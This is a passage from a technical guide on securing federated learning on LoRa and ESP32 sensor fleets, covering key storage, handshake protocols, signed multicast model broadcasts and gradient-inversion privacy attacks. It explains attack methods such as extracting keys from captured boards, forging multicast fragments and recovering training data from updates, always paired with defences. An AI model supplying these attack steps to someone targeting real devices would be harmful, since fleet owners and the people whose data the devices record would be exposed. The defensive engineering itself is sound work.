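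Over LoRa, the choice of cipher has little effect on battery life. Encrypting the 2,032-byte update from the previous section would take about 23 millijoules even with this slow version of PRESENT. Sending it at SF9 would take about 14 joules on the LoRa board measured earlier, roughly 600 times as much. Shortening the message can therefore save far more energy than switching to a faster cipher.

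### One stolen key exposes the whole fleet

The most serious weakness is in the first step of the handshake. Each board computes its device key from the master key, so every board has to hold the master key. Anyone who extracts it from one board can compute the device key of any other board whose identity they know. Identities are easy to collect because the boards send them unencrypted.

The attacker can then submit updates in the name of existing boards. If the server accepts any identity with a valid tag, the attacker can also invent new boards (a Sybil attack). With three real boards and equal sample counts, four invented boards would control 57% of the average.

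The attacker can also impersonate the server, because the server proves its identity with the same secret. The attacker could then sit between the server and the boards, read every new update, and send the boards a false global model.

Tursynbek and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers have no physical access and that boards store their keys securely. These assumptions may be reasonable for devices in a locked building, but not for sensors in a field.

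An attacker with a board in hand has several ways to get a key out:

- **Reading the memory.** The attacker connects to a debugging port left open after production, or reads the flash chip directly, and searches the copied firmware for the key.
- **Measuring power.** A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes. By recording many encryptions, the attacker can work out the key statistically.
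- **Causing a fault.** A brief disturbance to the supply voltage can make the processor skip an instruction, such as the check that blocks access to memory.

Huckelberry and colleagues rate memory reading as easy and the other two as difficult. They note that safeguards already built into many microcontrollers can stop memory reading. Using these safeguards means closing the debugging port and encrypting the flash before the device leaves the factory. A difficult attack that would not be worthwhile for one sensor may be worthwhile if it yields a master key for a thousand.

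### Safer places for the key

The simplest repair is to move the first step of the handshake to the factory, where the manufacturer computes each device key from the master key and writes only the device key to the board. HMAC is one-way, so a stolen device key does not reveal the master key. The messages and the server's calculations stay the same. I expect almost any fleet would benefit.

A secure element goes further by storing the key in a separate chip that computes with it but never releases it. A thief who steals the board can use its identity while they have the chip, but cannot copy the key to other machines. The ESP32-S3 offers similar protection without an extra chip. It can hold a key in write-once memory that software cannot read, and a built-in circuit computes HMACs with that key.

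Some ARM Cortex-M chips have TrustZone-M, a hardware feature that isolates a small trusted program from the rest of the software. Hristozov and colleagues used it on an nRF9160 chip so that the main program can have data encrypted but cannot read the keys. For message encryption, the isolation increased code size by 3% and computing time by 3 to 5%, and used about 600 more bytes of RAM. It protects the keys from someone who breaks into the main program remotely, but Hristozov and colleagues do not claim that it resists physical attacks.

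With per-device certificates, each board has its own private key, and the fleet's certificate authority signs the matching public key. The server needs no secret for each board, so a break-in at the server does not expose the boards' keys. Certificates make the handshake longer, adding 75 to 80% to its computing time in tests by Hristozov and colleagues when the devices authenticated with long-term Diffie–Hellman keys.

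The certificate authority can also fail. In October 2026, researchers disclosed that eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, a commercial authority, had private keys that anyone could work out, one of which was the number 4. Mangum (2026) argues in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* that microcontroller fleets probably avoided direct harm. A fleet's owner can limit this risk by running their own authority, keeping its signing key offline, and having the boards trust only that authority.

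| Key arrangement | Exposed by opening one board | Exposed by a break-in at the server |
|---|---|---|
| Master key on every board | All boards | All boards |
| Device key derived at the factory | That board | All boards, if the server holds the master key |
| Device key in a secure element | Use of that board's identity while the thief has the chip | All boards, if the server holds the master key |
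| Certificate for each board | That board | No board's private key |

The server should keep a list of registered boards and accept one update per identity per round. If two valid but different updates arrive under one identity in the same round, someone has probably copied the board's key, and the server can block that identity.

Physical differences between devices might also reveal a copy. In *Adaptive Device Fingerprint-Assisted Authentication for Resource-Constrained IoT Sensor Networks*, Swain (2026) combined a device-specific secret with measurements such as start-up time and clock drift. An ESP32 completed 1,000 authentication exchanges, each requiring about 4.6 milliseconds of local processing. Start-up time varied by only 0.23%, but Swain tested a single board, so the experiment cannot show whether these measurements distinguish one board from another.

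### Standard encryption instead of SPECK

The ESP32-S3 has built-in hardware for AES, the cipher that LoRaWAN uses, so it has little need for SPECK. The efficiency that *CryptoSRAM* (2025) reports for dedicated AES hardware at 110 MHz works out to about 1.15 nanojoules per byte, a twelfth of SPECK's figure. The chips and measuring methods differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

AES should run in an authenticated mode, such as CCM or GCM, which encrypts the message and produces the tag with a single key. This replaces the separate HMAC, so a programmer has fewer parts to combine wrongly. metaloomlabs' *USMP*, a library for the ESP32, uses AES-256-GCM with a handshake similar to the one above. If a device using GCM repeats a nonce under the same key, however, an attacker may be able to forge tags.

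In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published the Ascon standard, SP 800-232, for chips without AES hardware. Its algorithm Ascon-AEAD128 also encrypts and authenticates together, with a 128-bit key, nonce and tag. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) built a hardware engine for Ascon-128a, the earlier version behind the standard, for use with a 100 MHz processor. It handles a 4-byte message in 15 clock cycles, or 0.15 microseconds. This is a good result for a custom circuit, but it does not indicate how fast Ascon would run in software on an ordinary microcontroller.

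### DTLS, or EDHOC with OSCORE

A fleet can also use a complete standard protocol instead of a custom handshake. DTLS 1.3 adapts TLS, the protocol that secures websites, to networks that may lose or reorder packets. EDHOC is a compact handshake for small devices, and OSCORE uses the resulting keys to protect individual messages.

OSCORE keeps the update encrypted all the way to the server, even when a gateway translates between protocols. DTLS ends at such a gateway, which has to decrypt the message before passing it on.

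*Comparison of CoAP Security Protocols* (Preuß Mattsson, Palombini and Vučinić, 2025) calculates the handshake sizes below. The packet counts assume LoRaWAN's 51-byte limit at SF12 and exclude the headers of other protocols.

| Handshake | Bytes | SF12 packets |
|---|---|---|
| DTLS 1.3 with public keys | 894 | 18 |
| DTLS 1.3 with a pre-shared key and ECDH | 501 | 12 |
| EDHOC with signatures | 216 | 5 |
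| EDHOC with long-term Diffie–Hellman keys | 101 | 3 |

Tursynbek and colleagues' handshake probably takes about 325 bytes, assuming 32-byte random values and uncompressed public keys. EDHOC can therefore do a similar job in under a third as many bytes, without a master key on the boards.

After the handshake, DTLS 1.3 and OSCORE add about the same number of bytes to each message. An earlier version of the comparison, by Preuß Mattsson, Palombini and Vučinić (2024), gives 11 or 12 bytes for DTLS 1.3 and 11 to 14 for OSCORE, including an 8-byte tag.

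Encryption and authentication both fit on a microcontroller. Measurements on an nRF52840, a chip with a Cortex-M4 processor, contradict Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that devices this small cannot run TLS. Ac6's *Benchmark and comparison of OSCORE+EDHOC vs. (D)TLS* lists 52,023 bytes of flash for TLS 1.3, 58,097 for DTLS 1.3 and 41,156 for EDHOC with OSCORE. The TLS and DTLS figures come from *Low-Power IoT Communication Security* (2020).

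*EDHOC is a New Security Handshake Standard* (2024) cites a larger advantage: EDHOC needs up to four times less flash and RAM than DTLS 1.3 and 1.9 times less energy. The difference probably depends a lot on the software library and its settings. Hristozov and colleagues fit an early version of EDHOC together with OSCORE into only about 25 KB of flash and at most 4.5 KB of RAM.

On an nRF52832 chip using Bluetooth Low Energy, protecting a small request and its reply with OSCORE raised the measured energy use from 353 to 367 microjoules, or 3.9%. A coin cell held enough energy for 28,000 to 67,000 EDHOC handshakes, or 35 to 83 millijoules each, most of it used for computation. Over LoRa, transmission uses more energy than computation, because sending one 222-byte packet at SF9 takes about 1.5 joules.

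DTLS 1.3 is a sound choice for a Wi-Fi fleet, where a few hundred extra handshake bytes hardly matter. EDHOC with OSCORE suits LoRaWAN much better. With either one, the encrypted message still needs to include the training round number. Both protocols reject messages they have already received, but they may accept one that an attacker delayed, and neither identifies the training round a message belongs to.

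A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve exchange in all these handshakes, even in traffic recorded years earlier. *Efficient Implementation of CRYSTALS-KYBER Key Encapsulation Mechanism on ESP32* (2025) showed that a post-quantum replacement, Kyber, can run on an ESP32-S3. Kyber's smallest version exchanges about 1,570 bytes, which is little data for Wi-Fi but would take 32 LoRa packets at SF12.

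Memory may be the tighter limit. CNX Software's *ESP32-S3 gets post-quantum encryption with Aethyr Edge Node open-source firmware* (2026) reports that the firmware leaves 157 KB of the chip's 512 KB of RAM free. The intrusion detector's weights, gradients and running averages would fill almost all of that. Most sensor fleets can wait to adopt post-quantum encryption, because a soil-moisture model rarely needs to stay secret for decades, but a fleet of medical devices may have to fit it into memory now.

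## Broadcasting the global model to the whole fleet

A handshake gives a device and the server keys that only they share. This suits updates, because each device sends a different one. But the global model is the same for every device, so sending it to each one separately wastes airtime, and on LoRaWAN it wastes enough to prevent training.

A global-model message for 1,000 weights takes 2,027 bytes in the format of Zandberg and colleagues. At SF12, it fills 43 packets, including a 3-byte fragment header in each. By the airtime formula, a gateway with a 1% duty cycle needs 3.3 hours to send them. Sending the model to 300 devices one after another would take almost six weeks. With multicast, a whole group receives the same transmission, so sending the model takes 3.3 hours regardless of the number of devices.

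Pereira Moraes (2025), in *Over-the-air update of ML models on IoT devices for precision agriculture*, sent complete firmware containing a machine-learning model to a real STM32WL board by both unicast (to the board's own address) and multicast. Unicast took 450 fragments and 1 hour 19 minutes. Multicast ran at the slowest data rate, with smaller packets, and took 1,049 fragments and 9 hours 12 minutes. At those speeds, multicast becomes quicker than updating boards one at a time once there are seven of them. Updates to a federated fleet would be far smaller, since they need to carry only the weights and not the 50 kB of firmware around them.

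Pereira Moraes attributes part of the long multicast session to a 1% duty cycle, but at SF12 the packets' airtime was about 8.8% of the session, which is more than that limit allows. European rules allow a 10% duty cycle in a narrow band near 869.5 MHz, which many networks use for downlinks. In that band the 2,027-byte message would take 20 minutes.

A slow broadcast drains the devices' batteries because they have to keep their receivers on. A recent LoRa chip draws roughly 5 mA at 3.3 volts while listening, or about 200 joules in 3.3 hours. At that rate, two AA cells would last for about 125 rounds, even without any training or sending. *Targeted and Fully Automated Updates Over LoRaWAN for Energy-Efficient Edge AI* (Courageux-Sudan, Townend and Aral, 2025) describes a University of Vienna system that aims to reduce this energy use. Operators normally choose the transmission settings by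 hand, but this system chooses them automatically for the devices that need a new model, using one of three policies that balance device energy against total update time. It worked on a testbed, and in simulations of up to 300 devices the energy-saving policy cut the devices' energy use by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 compared with existing methods.

### From group key to rebuilt model

The LoRa Alliance designed its multicast and fragmentation packages mainly for firmware, but they can carry any file. Montagny and Augagneur (2024), in *LoRaWAN for advanced users*, describe the procedure, which for a global model looks like this:

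1. The server picks a group address and a random group key, and sends both to each device separately. It encrypts the group key under a key specific to that device. From the group key, both sides derive one session key for tags and another for encryption.
2. The server tells each device how many fragments to expect, how long they are and which group may send them. A free 4-byte field describes the file and could hold the training round.
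3. The server makes sure the device's clock is right, then gives it a start time, a frequency, a data rate and a time limit.
4. At the start time, the devices switch from Class A to Class C and listen. The gateway sends every fragment once, followed by some redundant ones.
5. Each device rebuilds the model and returns to Class A.

The redundant fragments come from erasure coding. Each is the XOR (a bit-by-bit combination) of about half the original fragments, and a device that missed some originals recovers them by solving equations. According to the LoRa Alliance's *LoRaWAN Fragmented Data Block Transport Specification v1.0.0* (2018), a device needs on average two more fragments than the file was split into, and seven more are enough 99% of the time. Tolerating 32 lost fragments takes only 130 bytes of memory beyond the file itself. The specification advises against the method for files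 of fewer than 20 fragments, so at SF7, where the model fits in 10 packets, the server would do better to split it into smaller fragments.

Even with multicast, the server has to send each device a separate command to open a new fragmentation session for every model, and battery devices also need a command telling them when to listen. The two commands are about 11 bytes each, but sending both to 300 devices at a 1% duty cycle takes about an hour at SF7 and 25 hours at SF12, far longer than sending the model itself. Version 1 of the specification allows several commands in one message and four open sessions per device, so the server could announce four rounds at once. A fleet that always listens at the same hour could do without the timing command.

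### Any member of the group can forge a broadcast

The LoRa Alliance's *LoRaWAN Specification v1.0.3* (2018) requires every device in a multicast group to share the same address and keys. A device checks a broadcast's authentication tag by recomputing it with the shared key, so any device that can check a broadcast can also forge one, as can anyone who extracts the key from a captured board.

The duty cycle limit makes the forgery easier. At SF12 and 1%, the server sends one fragment every 4.7 minutes, while an attacker who ignores the limit can send 42 fragments in two minutes. The attacker waits for the server's first fragment, decrypts it with the stolen key, and builds a false model that begins with the same 48 bytes. The other devices then receive the rest of the false model before the server's second fragment arrives. Under version 1 of the specification, a device drops further fragments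 once it has rebuilt the file, so the devices ignore the rest of the real model.

A false model does more harm than a false update because it isn't averaged with others. The irrigation boards would immediately use it to control watering and start their next round of training from it. The attacker could also design it to make the boards' next updates reveal more of their data.

Speeding up distribution can make forged updates harder to detect. In *Accelerating Update Broadcasts Over LoRaWAN Downlink via D2D Cooperation* (Singh and Borkotoky, 2026), each device that has finished downloading broadcasts a few fragments to its neighbours. In a 400-device network with a 1 km radius, this cut the time to deliver 10 kB to a device at the edge from 42 hours to 45 minutes. But the devices have to accept fragments from one another, so a forged fragment from a captured device looks like normal cooperation.

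The LoRa Alliance's *TS004-2.0.0 Fragmented Data Block Transport* (2022) warns that group keys are unsafe unless every device in the group keeps them in a tamper-proof secure element. Version 2 therefore adds a tag to the message that opens each device's session. The server computes this tag over the whole file with a key specific to the device, so a stolen group key is not enough to forge it.

This stops the attack above, but only where the software supports it. In Zephyr, an open-source operating system for microcontrollers, a published copy of the *frag transport* module supports only version 1. The tag also depends on a server that stores a secret key for every device. Anyone who copies those keys can forge models for the whole fleet. This is especially concerning if the network operator holds the keys and the fleet's owner runs the training.

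### Signing the whole model

The training server uses a private key to add a digital signature to the global model. The devices hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so opening a board doesn't help an attacker forge a model. The board must still protect the public key from being overwritten, or malware could replace it with the attacker's own.

The server hashes the model together with its identifier and round number, then signs the hash. A signature from either of the two common elliptic-curve schemes, ECDSA and Ed25519, takes 64 bytes, which is more than a whole SF12 packet holds. The server therefore signs the model once rather than each packet, and a device can check the signature only after it has rebuilt the model and recomputed the hash.

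As with a single tag on an update, one bad fragment makes the whole file unusable. An attacker with the group key can no longer install a false model, but can still ruin each round by sending forged fragments. To prevent this, the server can first broadcast a signed list of short fragment hashes, which lets devices discard forged fragments as they arrive. At 8 bytes per hash, the list for 43 fragments and its signature take nine extra packets. The owner can also split the fleet into groups with different keys. Only the captured board's group then loses the round, which narrows the search for that board. Once the owner finds it, the server sends a new group key to all the other boards.

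A large quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, and the quantum-resistant replacements are much longer. The table shows the 2,027-byte message with each type of signature added. The checking times are approximate and are for optimised code on a Cortex-M4 at 64 MHz.

| Signature scheme | Signature size | SF12 packets, with model | SF12 time at 1% | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
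| None | – | 43 | 3.3 h | – |
| ECDSA or Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 44 | 3.4 h | 20 ms |
| Falcon-512 | about 666 bytes | 57 | 4.4 h | under 10 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 93 | 7.2 h | 25 ms |
| SPHINCS+-128s | 7,856 bytes | 206 | 16 h | 0.1 s |
| SPHINCS+-128f | 17,088 bytes | 399 | 31 h | 0.3 s |

An elliptic-curve signature adds one packet. An ML-DSA-44 signature is longer than the model, and a SPHINCS+-128f signature makes up almost 90% of the broadcast. Listening to that broadcast for 31 hours would use about 1,800 joules, so two AA cells would last 13 rounds. The "f" stands for fast signing, which is of little use here because the server signs. The "s" version signs more slowly but halves the airtime.

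The time a device takes to check a signature hardly matters when it spends hours listening to the broadcast. A Cortex-M0+ is several times slower, and code written to be small can take more than a second, but either delay is acceptable because the check happens only once a round. Memory is a bigger concern, since fast ML-DSA code uses about 36 KB of RAM to check a signature. A device can free that space by checking the model before it sets up training.

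Most fleets can use Ed25519 or ECDSA for now. Recorded traffic can be decrypted years later, but a forged signature is useful only while devices still accept the scheme. However, a sensor may stay in the field longer than the scheme stays safe. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (Banegas, 2021) makes this point about devices that last more than a decade, and compares three quantum-resistant schemes, Falcon, Dilithium (the basis of ML-DSA) and LMS, with the elliptic-curve ones on microcontrollers. A long-lived device therefore needs a secure way to receive new signature-checking code.

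### Manifests and version numbers

A signature needs to cover more than the weights. Otherwise, an attacker could take a model the server signed for one type of sensor and send it to a different type. Zandberg and colleagues' message includes a model identifier and a round number, but no signature.

SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) is a standard way to package this information from the IETF, the body behind most internet standards. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest, a short file describing a piece of code or data, including where to find it, which devices it is for and how to verify it. The format was still a draft in June 2026, but an implementation already exists for RIOT, another operating system for microcontrollers. SUIT manifests use the same compact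 encoding as Zandberg and colleagues' messages, so a device can decode both with the same software.

The server signs the manifest, which contains the model's hash. If the server broadcasts the manifest first, a device can check the signature, the device type and the version number before it uses 200 joules listening for the model. It still has to rebuild the model before it can check the hash. Broadcasting a 300-byte manifest would take about half an hour at SF12.

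The version number prevents rollback, in which an attacker replays an old model whose signature is still valid. Each device stores the highest version it has accepted and rejects any model that is not newer. The training round number works well as the version number. A device should accept any higher number, not only the next one, because it may have missed some rounds.

The stored round number has to survive a reboot. The device should update it only after verifying the signature and hash, because otherwise a forged message with round number 1,000,000 could make it reject every real model afterwards. If the fleet's owner wants to return to an older model, the server signs the old weights again under a new number.

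An attacker who jams the broadcast can keep a device on an old model indefinitely. Version numbers do not prevent this, because the device receives nothing to check. The server can notice this if each device reports its current round with its update.

### Keeping the last good model

According to version 1 of the fragmentation specification, a device can save memory by rebuilding a file directly at its final address in flash. This is dangerous for a global model because a forged file would overwrite the working model before the device could check it. A safer design has two storage areas. The device rebuilds the new model in one, keeps using the current model in the other, and switches only after the new model has passed all the checks. For the irrigation network, the second area takes another 14.6 KB of flash.

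The device can also test the new model on a few of its own labelled samples and revert to the old one if accuracy collapses. In Zandberg and colleagues' design, each device already keeps a separate validation set, which could serve for this test. The threshold has to be loose because, with non-IID data, a legitimate global model may be less accurate on one board while improving accuracy across the fleet.

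The private key needs protection too. A firmware developer can keep a signing key offline and bring it out for each release, but a training server signs a new model every round, so it needs constant access to its key. The fleet should use a different key for firmware, so that someone who breaks into the training server and releases false models still cannot replace the devices' software.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

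A signature, like the tag on an update, shows where a model came from but not whether it is sound. If a captured irrigation board sends an inflated update in round 5 and the server averages it in, the server signs the result like any other model. The signature, hash and version number are correct, so every board installs the model.

A board that tests the global model on its own samples may notice if the model has become useless. It will probably miss a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, because its samples are unlikely to include those inputs. The server therefore has to deal with harmful updates before it combines them and signs the result.

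## Recovering training data from a captured update

Before combining updates, a server has to examine each one to catch any that are harmful, and this can show it what the devices recorded. Working backwards from an update to the data is called gradient inversion.

Encrypting the link hides updates from a listener but not from the server. On an unencrypted link, a listener needs both the update and the global model to recover training data. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker has to run the model to test guesses about the data.

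### When division returns the input

Many small networks start with a linear layer, in which each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a number called a bias. For neuron j:

**z_j = Σᵢ W_ji · xᵢ + b_j**

Training calculates how the error L responds to each weight and bias. A small change in the bias changes z_j by the same amount, while a small change in the weight W_ji changes z_j by xᵢ times that amount. The two gradients are therefore:

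**∂L/∂b_j = ∂L/∂z_j  and  ∂L/∂W_ji = (∂L/∂z_j) · xᵢ**

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves the input xᵢ. Suppose a device trains on one example with the input (0.2, 0.5), and one neuron's bias gradient is −0.4. Its weight gradients are −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08 and −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20. Dividing both by −0.4 gives 0.2 and 0.5. This works for any neuron whose bias gradient is not zero.

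Devices usually send new weights instead of gradients, but this doesn't protect the training data, because the attacker can subtract the old global model to get the changes. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step changes the weights by 0.0008 and 0.0020 and the bias by 0.0040. Dividing each weight change by the bias change still gives 0.2 and 0.5.

The attacker can often recover the target value as well as the input. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for forecasting models trained on squared error. With a single output, the last layer's bias gradient is twice the difference between the prediction and the target. If the recovered input makes the model predict 0.6 and that gradient is −0.4, the target was 0.8.

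The division works only with plain gradient descent. Tursynbek and colleagues' ESP32 boards used Adam, which scales each weight's change by the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by the same amount, so dividing reveals only whether each input was positive or negative.

### Separating the records in a batch

Devices often average the gradients over a batch of examples before changing the weights. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then returns a mixture of the inputs. If the batch also contains the input (0.8, 0.1) with a bias gradient of 0.3, the result is (−1.6, 1.7), which resembles neither input.

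ReLU, a common component of neural networks, makes the attack easier. It replaces a neuron's negative outputs with zero, and an example that produces a zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the attacker can recover that example exactly by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use each recovered example to find more:

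1. The attacker divides every neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient to get a list of candidates.
2. The attacker runs each candidate through the model with every possible label. A genuine example reproduces the observed bias gradients.
3. The attacker subtracts the genuine examples' share from the batch gradient.
4. Some neurons that several examples had activated now have only one left, so the attacker starts again.

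The attack was tested on smartphone motion data, using a randomly initialised two-layer network whose first layer had 1,000 neurons. After a single training step, it recovered every record in a batch of 64, 48% of a batch of 128 and 12% of a batch of 256. On handwritten digits, it recovered 48% of a batch of 64 but only 2% of a batch of 128, so the paper's claim of 94–100% recovery on images at batches of up to 128 holds for only some of its datasets.

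Each neuron can yield at most one example. The ESP32 intrusion detector has 64 neurons in its first layer, so this method could recover no more than 64 records from one step.

### Searching for data that match the update

Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general attack in 2019. The attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient those data would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the gradient the device sent:

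**x̂ = argmin over x of D(∇L(x), ∇L(x\*))**

Here x\* is the private data, and D measures how far apart the two gradients are. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues improved image recovery by comparing only the gradients' directions and penalising noisy images. According to Wei and colleagues, the 2019 attack handled batches of up to 8, and the 2020 version handled batches of 100.

Later evaluations suggest that these attacks rarely work on photographs in realistic conditions. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked five modern image networks after one training step on one photograph, assuming the attacker knew the label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the results ranged from 0.017 to 0.387, and only one network produced a picture with recognisable structure.

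Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, used small photographs and a ResNet-18 network to test devices that train for several steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging. Similarity between the recovered and original photographs was 0.13 to 0.23 when the attacker treated the update as a single step, and 0.30 to 0.53 when the attacker knew the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs and could simulate the training.

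Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging resists the attack by itself, but their results support this only when the attacker doesn't know the training settings. With known settings and batches of 16, the similarity was 0.53 after five epochs, no lower than the 0.51 after one. In a sensor fleet, the server's owner usually also wrote the firmware, and so probably knows the settings.

### Tests on sensor data

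Sensor fleets use smaller models and simpler data than these image experiments, and both help the attacker. Meijer and colleagues attacked models that forecast household electricity use from smart-meter readings, which can show when people wake up and when nobody is home. They measured reconstruction error on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 2.

One of the models had three fully connected layers, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. It has roughly 10,400 weights, about as many as the ESP32 intrusion detector, so it would fit on a microcontroller. After one training step on a single example, the attack recovered a London household's day of half-hourly readings with an error of 0.000006. The attacker in this test also had similar data from elsewhere, but the 2019 method had an error of only 0.004 without any.

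A temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns across time, was harder to attack. The reconstruction error was 0.21 with one example and 0.78 with a batch of four. When the attack favoured reconstructions that repeat periodically, the error for a batch of four fell to 0.47.

| Source | Data | Model | Batch | Local training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meijer and colleagues | Household electricity | Fully connected | 1 | 1 step | Error 0.000006 out of 2 |
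| Meijer and colleagues | Household electricity | Temporal convolutional | 4 | 1 step | Error 0.78 out of 2 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Smartphone motion | Two-layer, 1,000 neurons | 128 | 1 step | 48% of records exact |
| Guo and colleagues | Small photographs | ResNet-18 | 16 | 5 epochs | Similarity 0.53 with known settings, 0.13 without simulation |
| Valadi and colleagues | Large photographs | Five modern networks | 1 | 1 step | Similarity 0.02 to 0.39 |

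The risk has affected one real project. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project did not continue.

### What changes on a microcontroller

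None of these tests attacked an update from a real microcontroller. The effects below follow from the arithmetic and from the tests on larger machines.

Memory limits push microcontrollers towards training on one example at a time, which is the easiest case for an attacker to invert. Larger batches offer more protection, but the attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that moderately overestimating it generally did not hurt reconstruction and could improve it.

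**More local steps usually hinder the attacker.** Each irrigation board trained for 50 epochs before sending an update, so the weights changed many times and simple division no longer recovers the training data. Sending an update after only one or two examples is riskiest, especially in early rounds, when gradients reveal the most, according to Wei and colleagues.

**Training only the last layer exposes features instead of raw data.** On Kopparapu and Lin's Arduino, a frozen network turned each image into 256 numbers, called features, which were the last layer's inputs. An image's features didn't change between training passes, so each pass added a multiple of the same vector to the weights, and dividing the weight change by the bias change still recovers that vector. If the board trains on several images before the server contacts it, the attacker gets a mixture of their features.

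To recover the image, the attacker must also invert the frozen network, which looks nearly impossible here. The image has 27,648 values, and nearly all of the features were always zero, so a great many different images would produce the same features. But a better feature extractor would reveal more about the image. Kopparapu and Lin rejected a simpler classifier partly because feature vectors can reveal the input.

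**Quantisation protects an update better when the device sends whole weights than when it sends only the changes.** The boards used by Llisterri Giménez and colleagues sent whole weights. With 7 bits and weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the quantisation steps are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would hide most of the changes in the earlier example, which were 0.0008 to 0.0040. A device that sends only the changes fits the quantisation scale to their smaller range, which makes the steps finer. With 8 bits and changes between −0.004 and 0.004, the attacker recovers both inputs to within about 0.006.

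**Sparsification has to be heavy to help.** An attacker can recover the same input from any first-layer neuron's row of the update, so one complete row is enough. Keeping half of the changes may leave such a row intact, but keeping only the largest 0.1%, as Bandaru and colleagues did, would probably leave the attacker only a few of the largest input values.

**Non-IID data could make recovery harder or easier.** Guo and colleagues reconstructed four photographs with a similarity of 0.74 when each had a different label, but only 0.41 when all four had the same one. Wei and colleagues report that attackers can recover a whole batch of 16 when it contains only one or two classes and the examples look alike. Readings from one sensor often look alike, so an attacker who recovers a rough copy of one may be able to infer the rest.

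### Global models designed to leak

In the attacks described so far, the server follows the protocol and only studies the updates. A dishonest server can also send out a global model designed to isolate individual records.

Suppose a device has two records of soil moisture and temperature, (0.34, 0.6) and (0.58, 0.2). The server sets one neuron to activate when moisture is above 0.3 and another when it is above 0.5. Both records activate the first neuron, but only the wetter record activates the second. If each record contributes equally to both neurons, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the drier record:

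| | Bias gradient | Moisture gradient | Temperature gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with threshold 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.208 | −0.12 |
| Neuron with threshold 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.174 | −0.06 |
| Difference | −0.1 | −0.034 | −0.06 |

Dividing by −0.1 returns 0.34 and 0.6.

Guo and colleagues tested a version of this attack that adds a layer of 1,000 such neurons to the front of the model. It recovered 60 or 61 photographs exactly from batches of 64. The attack is hard to use on a microcontroller because firmware written for a fixed set of layers will not run an extra one. The added weights would also take about 192 KB, even if the input were only a day of 48 meter readings.

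Changing only the weights is the more realistic threat, because a device will load any weights that fit its model. In the attack described in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each pair of neighbouring neurons covers a thin slice of the data. A mathematical test shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it contains more, the server makes the slices thinner in the next round. The server needs to know only the range of each input, and it recovers numerical targets as well as inputs. The attack requires the device to train on the same records each round, so a device that discards its readings after each round would largely escape it.

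Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack needs only one round. By adjusting the first layer's biases, the server recovered every smartphone motion record in batches of up to 512. The server needed a batch of similar data to set the biases this well. Without that data, it recovered only about 11% of the records in a batch of 300.

A signature on the global model does not help, because the dishonest server holds the signing key. Guo and colleagues recommend that devices check the model's structure and weights before training. A microcontroller could look for neurons with nearly identical weights. Comparing every pair in the intrusion detector's first layer requires about 93,000 multiplications, which take a few milliseconds on an ESP32. This check would catch Diana and colleagues' attack but not one that changes only the biases. The accuracy test that protects against bad global models might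 catch both, since a model designed to leak data will often predict poorly.

### Learning about the data without recovering them

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or whether the data have some general property (property inference). For example, property inference might reveal that a farm irrigates at night.

Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that both participants and the server can carry out these attacks. Someone with a captured board could compare successive global models without seeing any other device's update. These attacks need several rounds and some outside knowledge, while gradient inversion can work from one update.

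### Adding noise on the device

Local differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from an update, including the server. Each device adds random noise before sending. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two inputs v and v′ and any set of outputs S:

**Pr[M(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(v′) ∈ S] + δ**

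Differential privacy requires any output to be almost as likely with one input as with the other, so seeing the output reveals little about which input was real. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of up to about 22,000. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. Each training round uses more of the privacy budget, so the total ε grows.

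You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough*, describe the two steps a device takes. First it clips the update g to a maximum length C, so that no unusual data can produce an unusually large update. Then it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight:

**g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C) + N(0, σ²)**

Adding noise takes little computation. Even at 1,000 clock cycles per weight, 1,000 weights take about 16 milliseconds at 64 MHz. The random numbers must come from a secure generator, because an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. Over LoRa, the extra airtime may be a bigger problem than the computation, because noise fills in weights that would otherwise be zero, and random values hardly compress.

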